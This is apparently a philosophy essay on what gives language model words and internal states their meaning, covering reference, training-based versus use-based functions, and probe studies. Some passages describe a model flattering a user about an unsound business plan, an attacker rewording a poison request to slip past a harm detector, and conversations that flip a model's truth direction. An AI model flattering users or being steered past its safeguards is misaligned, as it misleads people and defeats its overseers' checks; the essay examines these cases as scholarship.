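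The proposal works less well for names, because "Atlas" has no rule like the one for "today". Kaplan would say that the two firms use two words with the same spelling, and that we have to know which word someone is using before we can apply its character. The proposal doesn't explain what makes the bot's "Atlas" one word rather than the other.

Putnam suggested that "water" contains a hidden "around here", so that it means the liquid of the same kind as the stuff in our rivers. Tyler Burge objected that a traveller from Earth who lands on Twin Earth and calls the local liquid, XYZ, "water" is making a mistake. Her "water" still refers to the liquid on Earth, even though her "here" refers to Twin Earth as soon as she lands. A model that learned "water" on Earth and was then deployed on Twin Earth would seem to be in the same position.

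Finally, the proposal assumes that the model's strings express contents at all, which several philosophers deny.

### Reference from history

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words refer, though they don't consider their case conclusive. They compare two tokens of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants happen to trace one in the sand. Luke sends the other in a text message, having just seen Peano's name for the first time in an article that wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof. The ants' pattern is meaningless. Luke's message makes a false claim about Peano, even though Luke couldn't tell Peano from Gödel and has no substantive true beliefs about him. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because it belongs to a chain of uses that leads back to him.

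A model trained on the same article receives strings with the same history. This undermines a popular argument against reference, which assumes that a model's input is mere form. It leaves open whether the model belongs to a community of speakers as Luke does. Membership may require an implicit intention to use words as others do, and they warn against demanding more of models here than of children.

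If they are right, "Peano" refers to Peano in every deployment, because every copy of the weights inherits the same chain. They settle which meaning an ambiguous word has by appealing to the surrounding words and to the model's vectors, which tend to form separate clusters for separate senses. This method can distinguish "kiwi" the bird from "kiwi" the fruit, but not one "Atlas" from the other, because the words and vectors are the same for both. The difference in reference has to come from the histories of the two prompts, which lead back to separate acts of naming by two firms.

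Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, denies that history is enough to settle what a word refers to. Saul Kripke, whose work the argument relies on, also required each person who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Ostertag also asks why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Every encounter with H₂O in the history of the word was also an encounter with oxygen, so the history doesn't determine which one it refers to. Appealing to chemists doesn't help much, because their use of "water" varies. A chemist who asks for a warm water bath will accept ordinary water, but one running an isotope-sensitive experiment may not.

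This objection applies to Atlas. History can explain why the first firm's bot refers to the payroll software and not the ship tracker, since the tracker played no part in how that firm came to use the name. But because the server that runs the software has been involved all along, history can't explain why the bot refers to the software and not the server.

The oxygen problem mainly concerns how a community first attaches a word to one thing. A newcomer who borrows the word, whether Luke or a model, doesn't have to solve it again. Ostertag's point about intention is more damaging because it concerns the borrowing itself. He accepts that models' words could refer if models had such intentions or if reference didn't require them, but he doubts either condition holds.

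### Reference from intentions

Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs are meaningless, because a sentence has a meaning on a particular occasion only if its speaker has suitable intentions, and language models have none. They support the first premise with an example in which Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that she means the cricket bat. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false, which would mean that her intention, rather than the most natural interpretation, determines what "bat" means.

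If their conclusion is taken strictly, neither Atlas answer has any content, and the two differ only in what the customers come to believe. But they allow that an output might borrow from a user's earlier words, and the bot's "Atlas" repeats a name that the customer has just used with a particular product in mind. They also describe Sita repeating an ambiguous sentence that she has overheard. What she reports depends on the first speaker's intentions, even if she doesn't know them. It is unclear why a support bot couldn't pass on a customer's reference in the same way, unless doing so requires an intention to defer. That would bring the dispute back to Ostertag's first objection.

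*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model's outputs are true or false indirectly, because its designers intended it to produce true sentences in answer to questions, and succeeded. The author illustrates this with messages from his bank. He shares a first name and an e-mail account with his son, and both receive messages that begin "Message for SAMUEL". Each message refers to one particular Samuel, although no employee had either man in mind, because the bank and its customers have a standing practice in which the name refers to whoever filled in the form.

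The designers' intention is the same in every deployment and isn't about Atlas in particular. It could make the bots' answers true or false, but it couldn't determine which product they are about. The bank's messages suggest what else could determine this. Each firm set up its bot to answer questions about its own product, and each customer asked on that understanding, so the answers refer to different products.

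The essay rejects Steffen Koch's proposal that models inherit reference from the texts they learn from. It argues that training uses those texts only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy. Part of its evidence is ChatGPT's account of its own training, which is at best second-hand. When the author asks how reliable the account is, ChatGPT attributes its answers to published documents, not introspection.

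The comparison with counting is also doubtful. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that what words mean affects where they occur. A system that learns enough about where words occur may pick up much of the information that people associate with them. Counting how often "and" occurs would not provide that information.

### Reference from public practice and from interpreters

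Grindrod thinks the debate has relied too much on theories of thought. A model might have no thoughts and still use words meaningfully, because words already have meanings in the language. He adapts Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a naming practice. Producers deal with the named thing directly and add information about it. Consumers learn the name and some of that information from others, as we all do with Aristotle. Language models would only be consumers.

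On this view, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle in every deployment. "Atlas" is used in two practices, one at each firm, with that firm's staff and customers as its producers, and Grindrod needs to say which practice a bot has joined. Evans relied on the speaker's intention to decide this. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's alternative, on which events after an utterance can settle what it referred to. If the first customer then tries to open the payroll program, that could help make the answer about payroll, even though the model has already finished running.

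Grindrod also draws on Ruth Millikan, who explains a word's meaning by its function and by the history of copying that has kept the word in use. The bot's "Atlas" is in part a copy of the customer's "Atlas", which is a copy of the name on the firm's product. Two bots with identical activations thus produce words with different copying histories. This does not require the model to have any intentions. Grindrod leaves open how to explain words such as "that", because the usual accounts of them rely on gestures or shared perception.

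Cappelen and Dever also rely on facts outside the model, but give the interpreter a larger role. They think that theories of reference have depended too much on peculiarly human practices, such as pointing at a baby and naming it. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that rates loan applicants. They suggest that its output means "high risk" because people labelled the training cases as high or low risk and adjusted the network until its outputs matched the labels. If the training history leaves several interpretations open, they prefer the one that gives users the most knowledge.

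They also ask whether a network that learned to recognise ducks in Oslo still represents ducks after someone e-mails it to Austin. They list this among questions that may have no answer until speakers settle on one.

Suppose that SmartCredit's network is unreliable about people who speculate in bitcoin. Its output might then mean "high risk" or "either a bitcoin speculator or high risk". They argue from their principle about knowledge that the better interpretation depends on how many applicants are speculators and on whether the bank lends to speculators at all. Two banks running the same weights could therefore get outputs with different meanings, and a bank could change the meaning by changing its lending policy. That seems wrong. A new policy may make a different interpretation more useful, but it is hard to believe that it changes the meaning of an earlier output about Lucie, an applicant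 whom the bank had already turned down.

Baggio and Murphy place meaning in people's minds. They accept that an argument from history can cover names and words for natural kinds, but not "democracy" or "love", which lead back to concepts rather than objects. Even with names, they hold that, strictly speaking, only people refer. A string prompts a reader to construct a meaning in the same way whether it comes from Luke or from ants. The two Atlas answers would then differ because their readers think of different products. If a passer-by with no connection to either firm read both screens, the answers would presumably not differ. Yet the passer-by would want to know which Atlas each answer was about, and would expect that question to have a correct answer.

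On most of these views, the two answers can be about different products, but the views differ on whether this is due to the history of a name, a firm's purposes, the public practice or the reader's mind. Only the claim that outputs are strictly meaningless rules out any such difference. Among the other views, the simplest seems to be that the bot borrows the customer's use of the name, because this needs no new theory for machines and gives the passer-by's question an answer.

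### The sentence and the state behind it

None of this establishes what the activations represent. Cappelen and Dever concentrate on outputs and say that internal states will be harder, while Grindrod thinks a model can produce meaningful sentences without having any mind-like representations. The fact that a sentence is about the payroll software doesn't show that a vector that helped produce it represents that software. The customer and the firm may have supplied that part of the sentence's meaning on their own.

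An engineer who studied the vector for "Atlas" might find that it distinguishes a product from the mountain range and the Titan of Greek myth, and that later layers use this distinction, for instance to choose "running" over "eroding". No experiment on the activations could show that the vector distinguishes one firm's product from the other's, because the same vector occurs in both runs. If the vector has a content that explains the next word, the best candidate is something like "the product in question", which both deployments share. The vector would then resemble a character, and the two sentences would have different contents.

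Someone who holds that internal states have wide content could still say that the vector represents the payroll software in one run and the ship tracker in the other. But they would need a reason that applies to the vector itself, and the fact that the model borrowed a name from a customer applies only to the sentence.

### Slow switching

Burge's traveller makes a mistake when she first calls XYZ water. If somebody moves her to Twin Earth in her sleep and she never finds out, her word "water" still refers to H₂O in the first week. After she has spent twenty years drinking XYZ and talking to the locals about it, many philosophers would say that her word refers to XYZ. Burge described such cases in 1988, and philosophers call them slow switching. They disagree about whether she loses her old concept or keeps it alongside the new one.

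Cappelen and Dever discuss a related example from Evans, in which the reference of a name gradually changes. A young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Decades later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers mistake him for Turnip. At first they are still talking about the man who left when they use the name, and much of what they say is false. As they see more of the stranger, he becomes the main source of what they associate with the name, and eventually "Turnip" refers to him.

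Two processes could produce such a switch. The speaker may gather information from a new source, or she may join a community that uses the word for something else. The first can't happen in a model's weights if they are fixed. Users can type in news about the stranger, but it stays in the input and is lost when the conversation ends unless other software saves it. Joining a new community doesn't require any change in the model.

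Suppose the village has a chatbot trained on old letters about the man who left, and it prints "Turnip plays the fiddle". By now everyone in the village uses the name for the stranger. The sentence is about the stranger if the bot's words get their reference from how the villagers now use them, but it is still about the man who left if they get it from the history of the training texts, however long the bot remains in service. Cappelen and Dever also allow that the main source of a body of information can change because people's interests change, even if the information stays the same.

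There is a stronger case that the sentence switches to being about the stranger than that the model's internal state does. Suppose the first Turnip played the fiddle and the stranger doesn't. A villager who asks the bot about the stranger gets a false answer, and the natural explanation is that the model has stored correct information about somebody else. If the stored information had also switched to the stranger, it would be false, and we would lose that explanation.

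A name that reaches the model only through the prompt can change its reference at once. If the payroll firm replaces its software overnight and calls the new product Atlas too, the model will produce the same sentence from the same system prompt the next morning, but the sentence will be about the new product. The weights contain no older information about Atlas that could keep the name referring to the old one.

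## Weights trained for one job and used for another

A name's history may determine which product a bot's answer is about, but not what the internal states that produce the answer represent. According to an influential approach based on function, a state represents whatever it is supposed to carry information about. This approach is hard to apply to language models because they usually have several jobs in succession. Developers train a model to predict text (pre-training) and then usually adjust it towards answers that raters prefer (fine-tuning). Someone then uses it for their own purpose, such as answering factual questions.

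Suppose an engineer finds a state, R, in such a model that makes the reply "True" more likely. R is active when the model reads "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and inactive when it reads "Paris is the capital of Spain". It is also active for the false statement "The colour red enrages bulls", which people often write and many believe. R could represent that people tend to write the statement, that they believe it, or that it is true. All three interpretations fit the statements about capitals, but R is wrong about bulls only if it represents that the statement is true.

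### The job a model was trained for

The fullest etiological answer is in *The Vector Grounding Problem* by Coelho Mollo and Millière (first circulated in 2023, published in 2026). Stevan Harnad had asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from what people read into them. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same about the vectors in a model that has learned only from text. They argue that a state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions.

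To represent something, a state must carry information about it, possibly through a long causal chain. People see bulls and write about them, and models learn from what they write. Most of us are connected to enriched uranium just as indirectly, since we have only read or heard about it, and our thoughts are still about uranium. Evolution, learning or training must also have kept the state because carrying that information helped, which gives the state a job at which it can fail. Smoke carries information about fire but has no such job, so it can't be mistaken and doesn't represent fire.

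Their main argument is that fine-tuning supplies such a history. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and prefer whichever is more accurate. A common method, direct preference optimisation, then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y^+$ is the answer the judges preferred, and $y^-$ is the one they rejected. $p$ is the probability the model currently gives an answer, and $p_0$ is the probability it gave that answer before this stage. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ helps control how far the model drifts from its earlier behaviour. The expression falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that states which help the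 model give accurate answers persist through this training because they carry information about how things are, and that they therefore acquire the function of carrying that information. If R is one of these states, it represents that a statement is true, and it misrepresents the statement about bulls.

A model's states can have content even if the model is unreliable. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm is less harmful than missing a real predator, but their alarm states still represent predators.

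Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, could determine whether a model's states have content, when models owe most of their abilities to pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content is separate from how impressive the system is, since many simple organisms have states with content. That seems right, but states that fine-tuning hardly changes still pose a problem. Suppose one such state, R, formed during pre-training. It may have persisted because it helped with accuracy, or because nothing in fine-tuning affected it. Its survival looks like selection only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know whether fine-tuning would have weakened R if R had not helped with accuracy.

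Their argument from pre-training is more tentative. In pre-training the quantity to reduce is

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which measures only how well the model predicted each token $x_t$ from the tokens before it. They call predicting the next token the model's proximate function, and ask whether its states could also have ultimate functions that concern the world. A model can predict text by memorising sequences or by keeping track of the situation that the text describes. Since there are usually far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, keeping track is more economical. In Othello, for instance, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and a model that tracks the board can treat them alike. Pre-training may therefore select for states that track the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this most plausible where fixed rules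 govern the text, as they do in game transcripts, and ordinary writing has few such rules.

A resemblance between a model's states and the world would not be enough for those states to represent the world. The vectors for colour words, for example, are related to one another somewhat as the colours are. But some mapping exists between almost any two sets of things, so if a mapping were enough, nearly anything would represent nearly anything. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also denies that correspondence is sufficient, but treats whether models trained on text represent things in the world as an open empirical question.

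### Statistics, beliefs and facts

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges the claim that language models have the right history of selection. It concludes that the activation vectors of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgements as raters. On this view, R may have begun by representing that people write such statements and ended by representing that people believe them, so it was never wrong about bulls.

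The two formulas help show why someone might think so. The pre-training formula contains only tokens. If most texts on the subject say that red enrages bulls, a state that makes this sentence more probable improves the model's predictions. The fine-tuning formula contains only answers and a choice between them. If the judges believe the myth, they will choose the answer that repeats it, and training will strengthen whatever produced that answer.

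Evolution is different, because a frog that snaps at pellets instead of flies goes hungry whatever anyone believes about flies. Cojocariu uses this contrast in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* to argue that teleosemantics loses its force when philosophers apply it to language models. In his view, the models get their connection to the world from human raters, while a cat that tracks a mouse has its own.

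Borrowing can't be the whole objection, because people do it too. A child whose parents praise her for saying that whales are mammals acquires a belief about whales, not about her parents' opinions. Cojocariu would answer that children encounter animals before they learn words for them, and that language attaches to those earlier encounters. This doesn't cover uranium, which most adults never encounter, but they can connect it with things they have seen and handled. The objection must then be that a model borrows all its connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this complete dependence is a substantial difference from biological cases, but they don't think it deprives a model's states of content.

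*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related argument about disquotation, the step from the sentence "Snow is white" to snow itself. People take this step when they check a claim against the world, directly or indirectly. According to the paper, language models can't take it, because they operate entirely within human language about the world. In fine-tuning, however, a conscientious judge takes the step and changes the model accordingly. The dispute is partly over whether someone else's check can give the model's states a function.

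Whether fine-tuning points R at beliefs or at facts may also depend on how the raters work. The rewards follow the raters' beliefs if they answer from memory, but can go against their earlier beliefs if they look things up. For some programming tasks, developers reward the model only if its code passes a set of automated tests, so a solution that every expert expected to fail can still earn a reward. The conclusion about beliefs therefore seems more plausible for folklore than for code, and one model could contain states of both kinds. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept. For example, R might track statements that confident writers make and raters seldom penalize.

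These answers differ on what training achieves, but according to all of them, training determines the content. Suppose a firm downloads a model that has only been pre-trained and gets it to answer factual questions by putting a few sample questions and answers in the prompt. If pre-training gives states only statistical content, R still represents what people tend to write, even if every answer the firm receives is correct.

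### The job a model has now

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, proposes that present use determines content instead. (Metasemantics is the study of what gives things their content.) People make and use AI systems for their own purposes, so the author suggests that human intentions may help determine the functions of the systems' parts.

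The proposal defines a system's deployment function as whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A component has the deployment function of doing F if doing F helps the system perform one of its own deployment functions. A chatbot that a firm deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it only to predict text. If a component R helps the chatbot answer by carrying information about which statements are true, then carrying that information is R's function, and R represents truth.

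Clint Hurshman objected in 2024 that most components of a neural network have no functions that derive from intentions. He reasoned that a watchmaker knows what each spring is for, but nobody writes a network's inner workings by hand, and engineers have no beliefs about what most of its components do.

The reply in the abstract uses the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know this, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea, and the plates help it do so. The author concludes that forming plates was the minerals' function. In the same way, an engineer who intends only for a chatbot to answer questions can indirectly give functions to components she has never heard of.

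This answers Hurshman, but it doesn't count against etiological functions. If Roman builders kept to a recipe because their harbours lasted, the minerals also have a history of selection for forming plates. The two approaches differ about the first batch. Suppose a builder mixed it for use in seawater and was lucky with the ingredients. Its minerals had a deployment function as soon as he poured it, but no etiological function yet. A language model on its first day in a new job is in a similar position.

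The author sets three requirements for a theory of functions in AI. First, it should allow for malfunction, which Robert Cummins's weaker notion of function doesn't. For Cummins, a part's function is whatever it contributes to a capacity we want to explain, so a part that stops contributing just has a different role. But when people deploy a system to do something, it is supposed to do it, so a part that stops contributing is malfunctioning. Second, the theory should allow for misrepresentation, which occurs when a component has the job of carrying information about something and fails. Etiological functions meet both these requirements. Third, the theory should be relevant to what researchers want to explain, and the author thinks only deployment functions meet this requirement. People who study the insides of models mostly want to predict and repair failures at the tasks we use the models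 for now, and are less interested in the roles that training happened to stabilise.

That describes much of this research fairly, but it gives deployment functions only a limited advantage. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect a good theory of content to help predict what happens when researchers intervene on a state. Steering R changes the next token in the same way in every deployment with the same input, so attributing content that varies between those deployments can't improve the prediction. It could help predict whether an answer that R produces will be useful to the people who asked for it.

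Misrepresentation is also hard to explain in terms of deployment functions. A component has a deployment function only if it contributes by performing it. R can fail occasionally and still have the function of tracking truth, as long as it usually helps by tracking truth. But suppose someone deploys the model only on questions about popular myths, and R is active for every myth. R never helps there by tracking truth, so it seems to have no truth-tracking function and can't misrepresent anything as true. An engineer who had relied on R as a truth detector in the laboratory would say that it was failing badly. If training gave R its job, she is right, just as a damaged pineal gland is failing at a job it no longer performs.

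### One state, two deployments

Suppose a quiz publisher uses a model to check which quiz answers are correct, and a polling firm uses the same weights to predict what most people would say. Both give the model the prompt "Answer True or False: the colour red enrages bulls." R is active in both copies, and both answer "True".

R helps the publisher by carrying information about what is true, and the polling firm by carrying information about what people believe. It can do both because truth and popular belief usually coincide. If deployment functions determine content, R's content differs between the two firms even though its activity is the same. Functions that come from training can't differ in this way, because both copies have the same training.

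| What gives R its function | Content and verdict at the publisher | Content and verdict at the polling firm |
|---|---|---|
| Present use | "This is true": wrong | "People believe this": right |
| Fine-tuning that selected for accuracy | "This is true": wrong | "This is true": wrong |
| Fine-tuning that selected for agreement with raters | "People believe this": right | "People believe this": right |

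A deployer's use of the model can only select a state's content from the information the state already carries. If somebody uses the model to predict lottery numbers, R doesn't come to represent lottery numbers, because it carries no information about them that could contribute to the predictions.

The contrast between the two approaches depends on the assumption that etiological functions stop accumulating when training ends. In the draft of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested that examples in a prompt could give a model a temporary function without changing its weights. Their example was a prompt that shows the model how to match colour words with numerical colour codes, a task at which success depends on the colours. If they are right, a prompt can change a state's etiological content, though two firms that send the same prompt would still get the same content.

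A history of use might create a real difference between the firms. Suppose the polling firm tries five models and keeps the one that predicts best. Natural selection keeps or discards whole animals and still gives functions to their hearts, so keeping a whole model might give functions to its parts. R could then acquire the etiological function of tracking beliefs at the polling firm but not at the publisher, without any change to the weights. An etiological theorist who wants to avoid this result has to explain why choosing among finished models is the wrong kind of selection.

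### Misuse, mixed purposes and conflicting ones

Since people can use a system for almost anything, the definition of a deployment function covers fraud too. A fraudster might use the publisher's model to write lies about an investment. R could keep its content, because representing what is true would help the model avoid saying it.

A state that detects dangerous requests is a harder case. Suppose the state normally activates when a request is harmful and makes the model refuse, but an attacker rewords a request for a poison so that the state stays inactive. The developer will say that the state failed to recognise a harmful request. But detecting harm does not help the system do what the attacker uses it for, so relative to his purpose the state has no such function and made no mistake. An etiological theory gives the simpler verdict that the state made a mistake, because it acquired the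 function of detecting harmful requests in fine-tuning and failed to perform it.

Counting only established uses would exclude the attacker, just as a chair isn't for breaking windows merely because somebody once broke one with it. But a large, long-running fraud would still count as an established use. Ignoring users and counting only the purposes of designers and deployers would give up part of the definition, and deployers can be fraudsters too.

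A single deployer may also have several purposes. Suppose an insurer deploys a bot to explain and sell policies, and one of the bot's states responds to hesitant messages. The state helps with explaining by marking customers who are confused, and with selling by marking those who are reluctant to buy. A customer who is eager to buy writes, "I'm not sure whether this covers my mother." The state correctly marks her as confused but wrongly marks her as reluctant. It seems to have both contents, unless its content is "confused or reluctant", which brings back the disjunction problem. Etiological theories face the same difficulty, because fine-tuning often rewards answers for being helpful, harmless and honest, and one state may have helped with all of these. But whatever content these theories assign to the state, it has that content in every deployment.

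When a user and a deployer want different things, the definition gives no way to rank their aims. Suppose a firm runs a business adviser mainly to keep its subscribers happy, and a subscriber uses it to find out whether her plan is sound. Her sales forecast activates a state that leads the model to praise the plan. States of this kind correlate with what pleases subscribers and, more weakly, with what is sound. Her forecast pleases her, but it is hopeless, so the state serves the firm's purpose but not hers.

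If the deployer's purpose takes priority, the state is correct and the subscriber can complain only about the firm. The state's content changes from one subscriber to the next if the user's purpose takes priority instead. The state could also represent one thing for the firm and another for her, which is consistent, but then we can't say whether it is correct without saying for whom. An etiological theory would give one answer, though it might not favor the subscriber. If the raters preferred flattering responses, the state's job may have been to please people from the start.

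The deployment view therefore seems better at describing what people can expect of a system than at determining what a state inside it represents. The subscriber has good reason to call the praise a failure even without knowing which states produced it.

### Language layers that process images

Weights trained on text can also be used to process other kinds of data. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu, Grover and colleagues took GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and froze the self-attention and multi-layer perceptrons in all its layers. They then trained a new input layer, a new output layer and a small number of other parameters on tasks such as sorting tiny photographs into ten categories. The input layer turned patches of pixels into vectors that the frozen layers could process.

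With the frozen language layers, the system classified 68.2% of the photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Lu and colleagues also froze layers with random weights and trained the same small set of parameters around them. That system got 61.7%, so the language training helped, but most of the performance didn't depend on it.

They also reported that the frozen model did about as well as a transformer trained in full on each task. Rothermel, Li and colleagues disputed this later in 2021 in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*. They found that the result came from a failure to tune the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in training. With a better learning rate, pre-training on text still helped, but only if they then trained the whole model.

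If present use determines content, the activations in the frozen layers represent features of the photographs, since they help to classify photographs by carrying information about them. An etiological theory can also give the activations this new content while the frozen weights stay the same, provided there is some new training around those weights, because the weights and the activations have different histories. Pre-training selected the frozen weights for their work on text. Lu and colleagues' training then selected an input layer that produced useful activation patterns inside those weights, so the patterns have a history of selection for carrying information about photographs. The same is true of the patterns in the layers with random weights, even though nothing had selected those weights.

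Other researchers have connected images to language models in a way that probably preserves more of the old content. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2023) trained only a linear map from the activations of a vision model to the input of a frozen language model. The language model could then often write accurate captions. Its layers presumably treat the input from a photograph of a dog much like text about dogs. More recent systems often train on images, text and actions together, so fewer of their states were first used for text alone.

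Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a frozen language model keeps whatever content it already had when someone connects it to a vision model, and gains no new content about the world. But the connection may add content, because training the linear map between the two models also selects activation patterns for carrying information about what a photograph shows. They could answer that this training rewards the model for matching a human caption, even when that caption wrongly calls a wolf a dog.

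## A conversation that reverses a model's "factual" direction

A conversation adds to a model's input, so it changes the model's activations without any new training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied how this affects a direction that separates true answers from false ones. After a few exchanges, false answers on the topic under discussion lay further along the "factual" direction than true ones. The activations for particular answers had changed, while the weights and the direction stayed the same.

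### A probe for factual answers

Lampinen and colleagues ran their main experiments on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. They had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct, then filtered them by hand. "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed by favouring one word. Generic questions covered basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and the model's identity, such as "Are you a large language model?" Other questions covered the topic of a particular conversation.

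They gave the model each question with "Yes" already filled in as its answer, and again with "No", and recorded the activations at that word. This reveals how the model represents answers it would never give, as well as the ones it would. They then fitted a logistic regression, a kind of linear probe, on 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing. The probe gives answer $y$ to question $q$ a score $\phi(q, y)$, which is positive if it classifies the answer as factual. To summarise a set of questions, they computed a margin,

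$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, y_i^+) - \phi(q_i, y_i^-)\right],$$

where $y_i^+$ is the correct answer to question $q_i$ and $y_i^-$ is the incorrect one.

Suppose the correct answers to two questions score 2 and 1 before a conversation, and the incorrect answers score −1.5 and −0.5. The margin is (2 + 1.5) + (1 + 0.5) = 5. If the correct answers score −1 and −2 after the conversation, and the incorrect ones 0.5 and 1, the margin is (−1 − 0.5) + (−2 − 1) = −4.5. A negative margin means that, on balance, the probe scores incorrect answers above correct ones. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the margin, because it uses only the differences between scores.

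### Opposite day

At first, Lampinen and colleagues fitted the probe only on questions with no conversation before them. They then put a short script before the test questions in which the user announces that today is opposite day, and the model then claims that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is far larger than the Sun. After this script, the probe scored the false answers to new science questions higher than the true ones. A direction for ethical answers, found in the same way, also reversed. The researchers found similar reversals in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B.

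The reversal probably happened because this probe had never learned to distinguish true answers from appropriate ones. Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer factually, so in an ordinary prompt the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give. On opposite day the appropriate answer is false, and the probe tracked the appropriate answer.

For their remaining experiments, Lampinen and colleagues added generic questions with the opposite-day script to the training set and labelled the answers by whether they were factually true. To fit this larger set, a direction has to separate true from false whether or not the model is playing opposite day.

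### Consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues tested the improved probe on two conversations. In the first, part of a published exchange, a user questions a model about its consciousness. In the second, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions regard as centres of energy in the body, and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, but the researchers put the text into its context window as if it had.

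Generic facts roughly kept their place in both conversations, but the margin for questions on the topic of the conversation became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as this table of the percentage it got right shows:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
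| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in what a model states or does after its context grows. By that definition, Gemma's beliefs about chakras shifted. The probe shows that something inside the model changed along with its answers.

The chakra result is easier to interpret than the one about consciousness. Lampinen and colleagues treated it as factual that Gemma doesn't experience qualia (subjective conscious experiences), which is a more contentious claim than that sound can't cross a vacuum. They chose the chakra conversation partly because its questions have less ambiguous answers.

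The stability of generic facts may partly reflect how the researchers chose the layer to study. One criterion was how well the probe still worked on generic questions inside the conversations, which favours a layer where generic facts hold steady. However, the pattern was much the same at every layer where the probe could reliably detect factuality, starting about a third of the way through the model.

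They also tried contrast-consistent search, which uses no labelled answers and finds a direction that scores "Yes" and "No" to the same question consistently. The directions it found often classified even generic facts worse than chance after a conversation. So whether generic facts stay correctly classified depends on the probe as well as the model.

### Replays, arguments and stories

Lampinen and colleagues varied the conversation to see what caused the reversal. The result was similar whether Gemma wrote its own side of the discussion about consciousness or the researchers replayed somebody else's text, so the reversal doesn't require the model to have produced the claims itself.

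In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The factuality reading swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. In a further exchange added to the chakra conversation, the user reveals that the model has been undergoing an evaluation, and the model criticises its earlier replies. This single exchange moved the margin for chakra questions a long way back towards the correct answers, though it didn't become positive.

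Stories had much less effect than the conversations. Adding a story about a civilisation inside the Sun to Gemma's context barely changed the readings. A story about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious changed them somewhat more.

The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The smallest model may be worse at using a long context.

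### A push that changes its effect

Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, using a direction in the activations just before the model answers that predicts whether the answer to a generic question will be "Yes". With no conversation in the context, pushing the activations along this direction made Gemma more likely to say "Yes", as expected. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to say "No" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, the push still made "Yes" more likely.

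Adding the same vector to the same model can have opposite effects in different conversations. Later layers also use the activations at earlier positions, which contain information from the conversation. The weights determine how the layers combine these activations with the added vector, so the vector's effect can depend on the conversation.

The result doesn't show what the main probe detects, because the steered direction comes from the position before the answer and the main probe is applied to the answer itself. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a causal role for the main probe's direction. They also note that they studied few conversations and concepts, that asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing, and that they don't know what mechanism produces the reversals.

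The reversed push is also a difficulty for a simple account of how context and steering combine. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the context as evidence about which concept applies, such as whether the model should answer as a moral nihilist. For a concept $c$, its alternative $c'$ and a context $x$,

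$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

The examples in the prompt change the last term, and steering changes the term before it. Suppose the total starts at −4, a probability of about 2%. Evidence that adds 4 raises the probability to 50%, and another 4 raises it to about 98%, so behaviour can change suddenly even though the evidence builds up steadily. Steering that adds 2 halves the evidence needed to reach 50%. Bigelow and colleagues tested this account on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, using five sets of questions about personality and outlook. On data they had held back, the predicted probabilities correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98.

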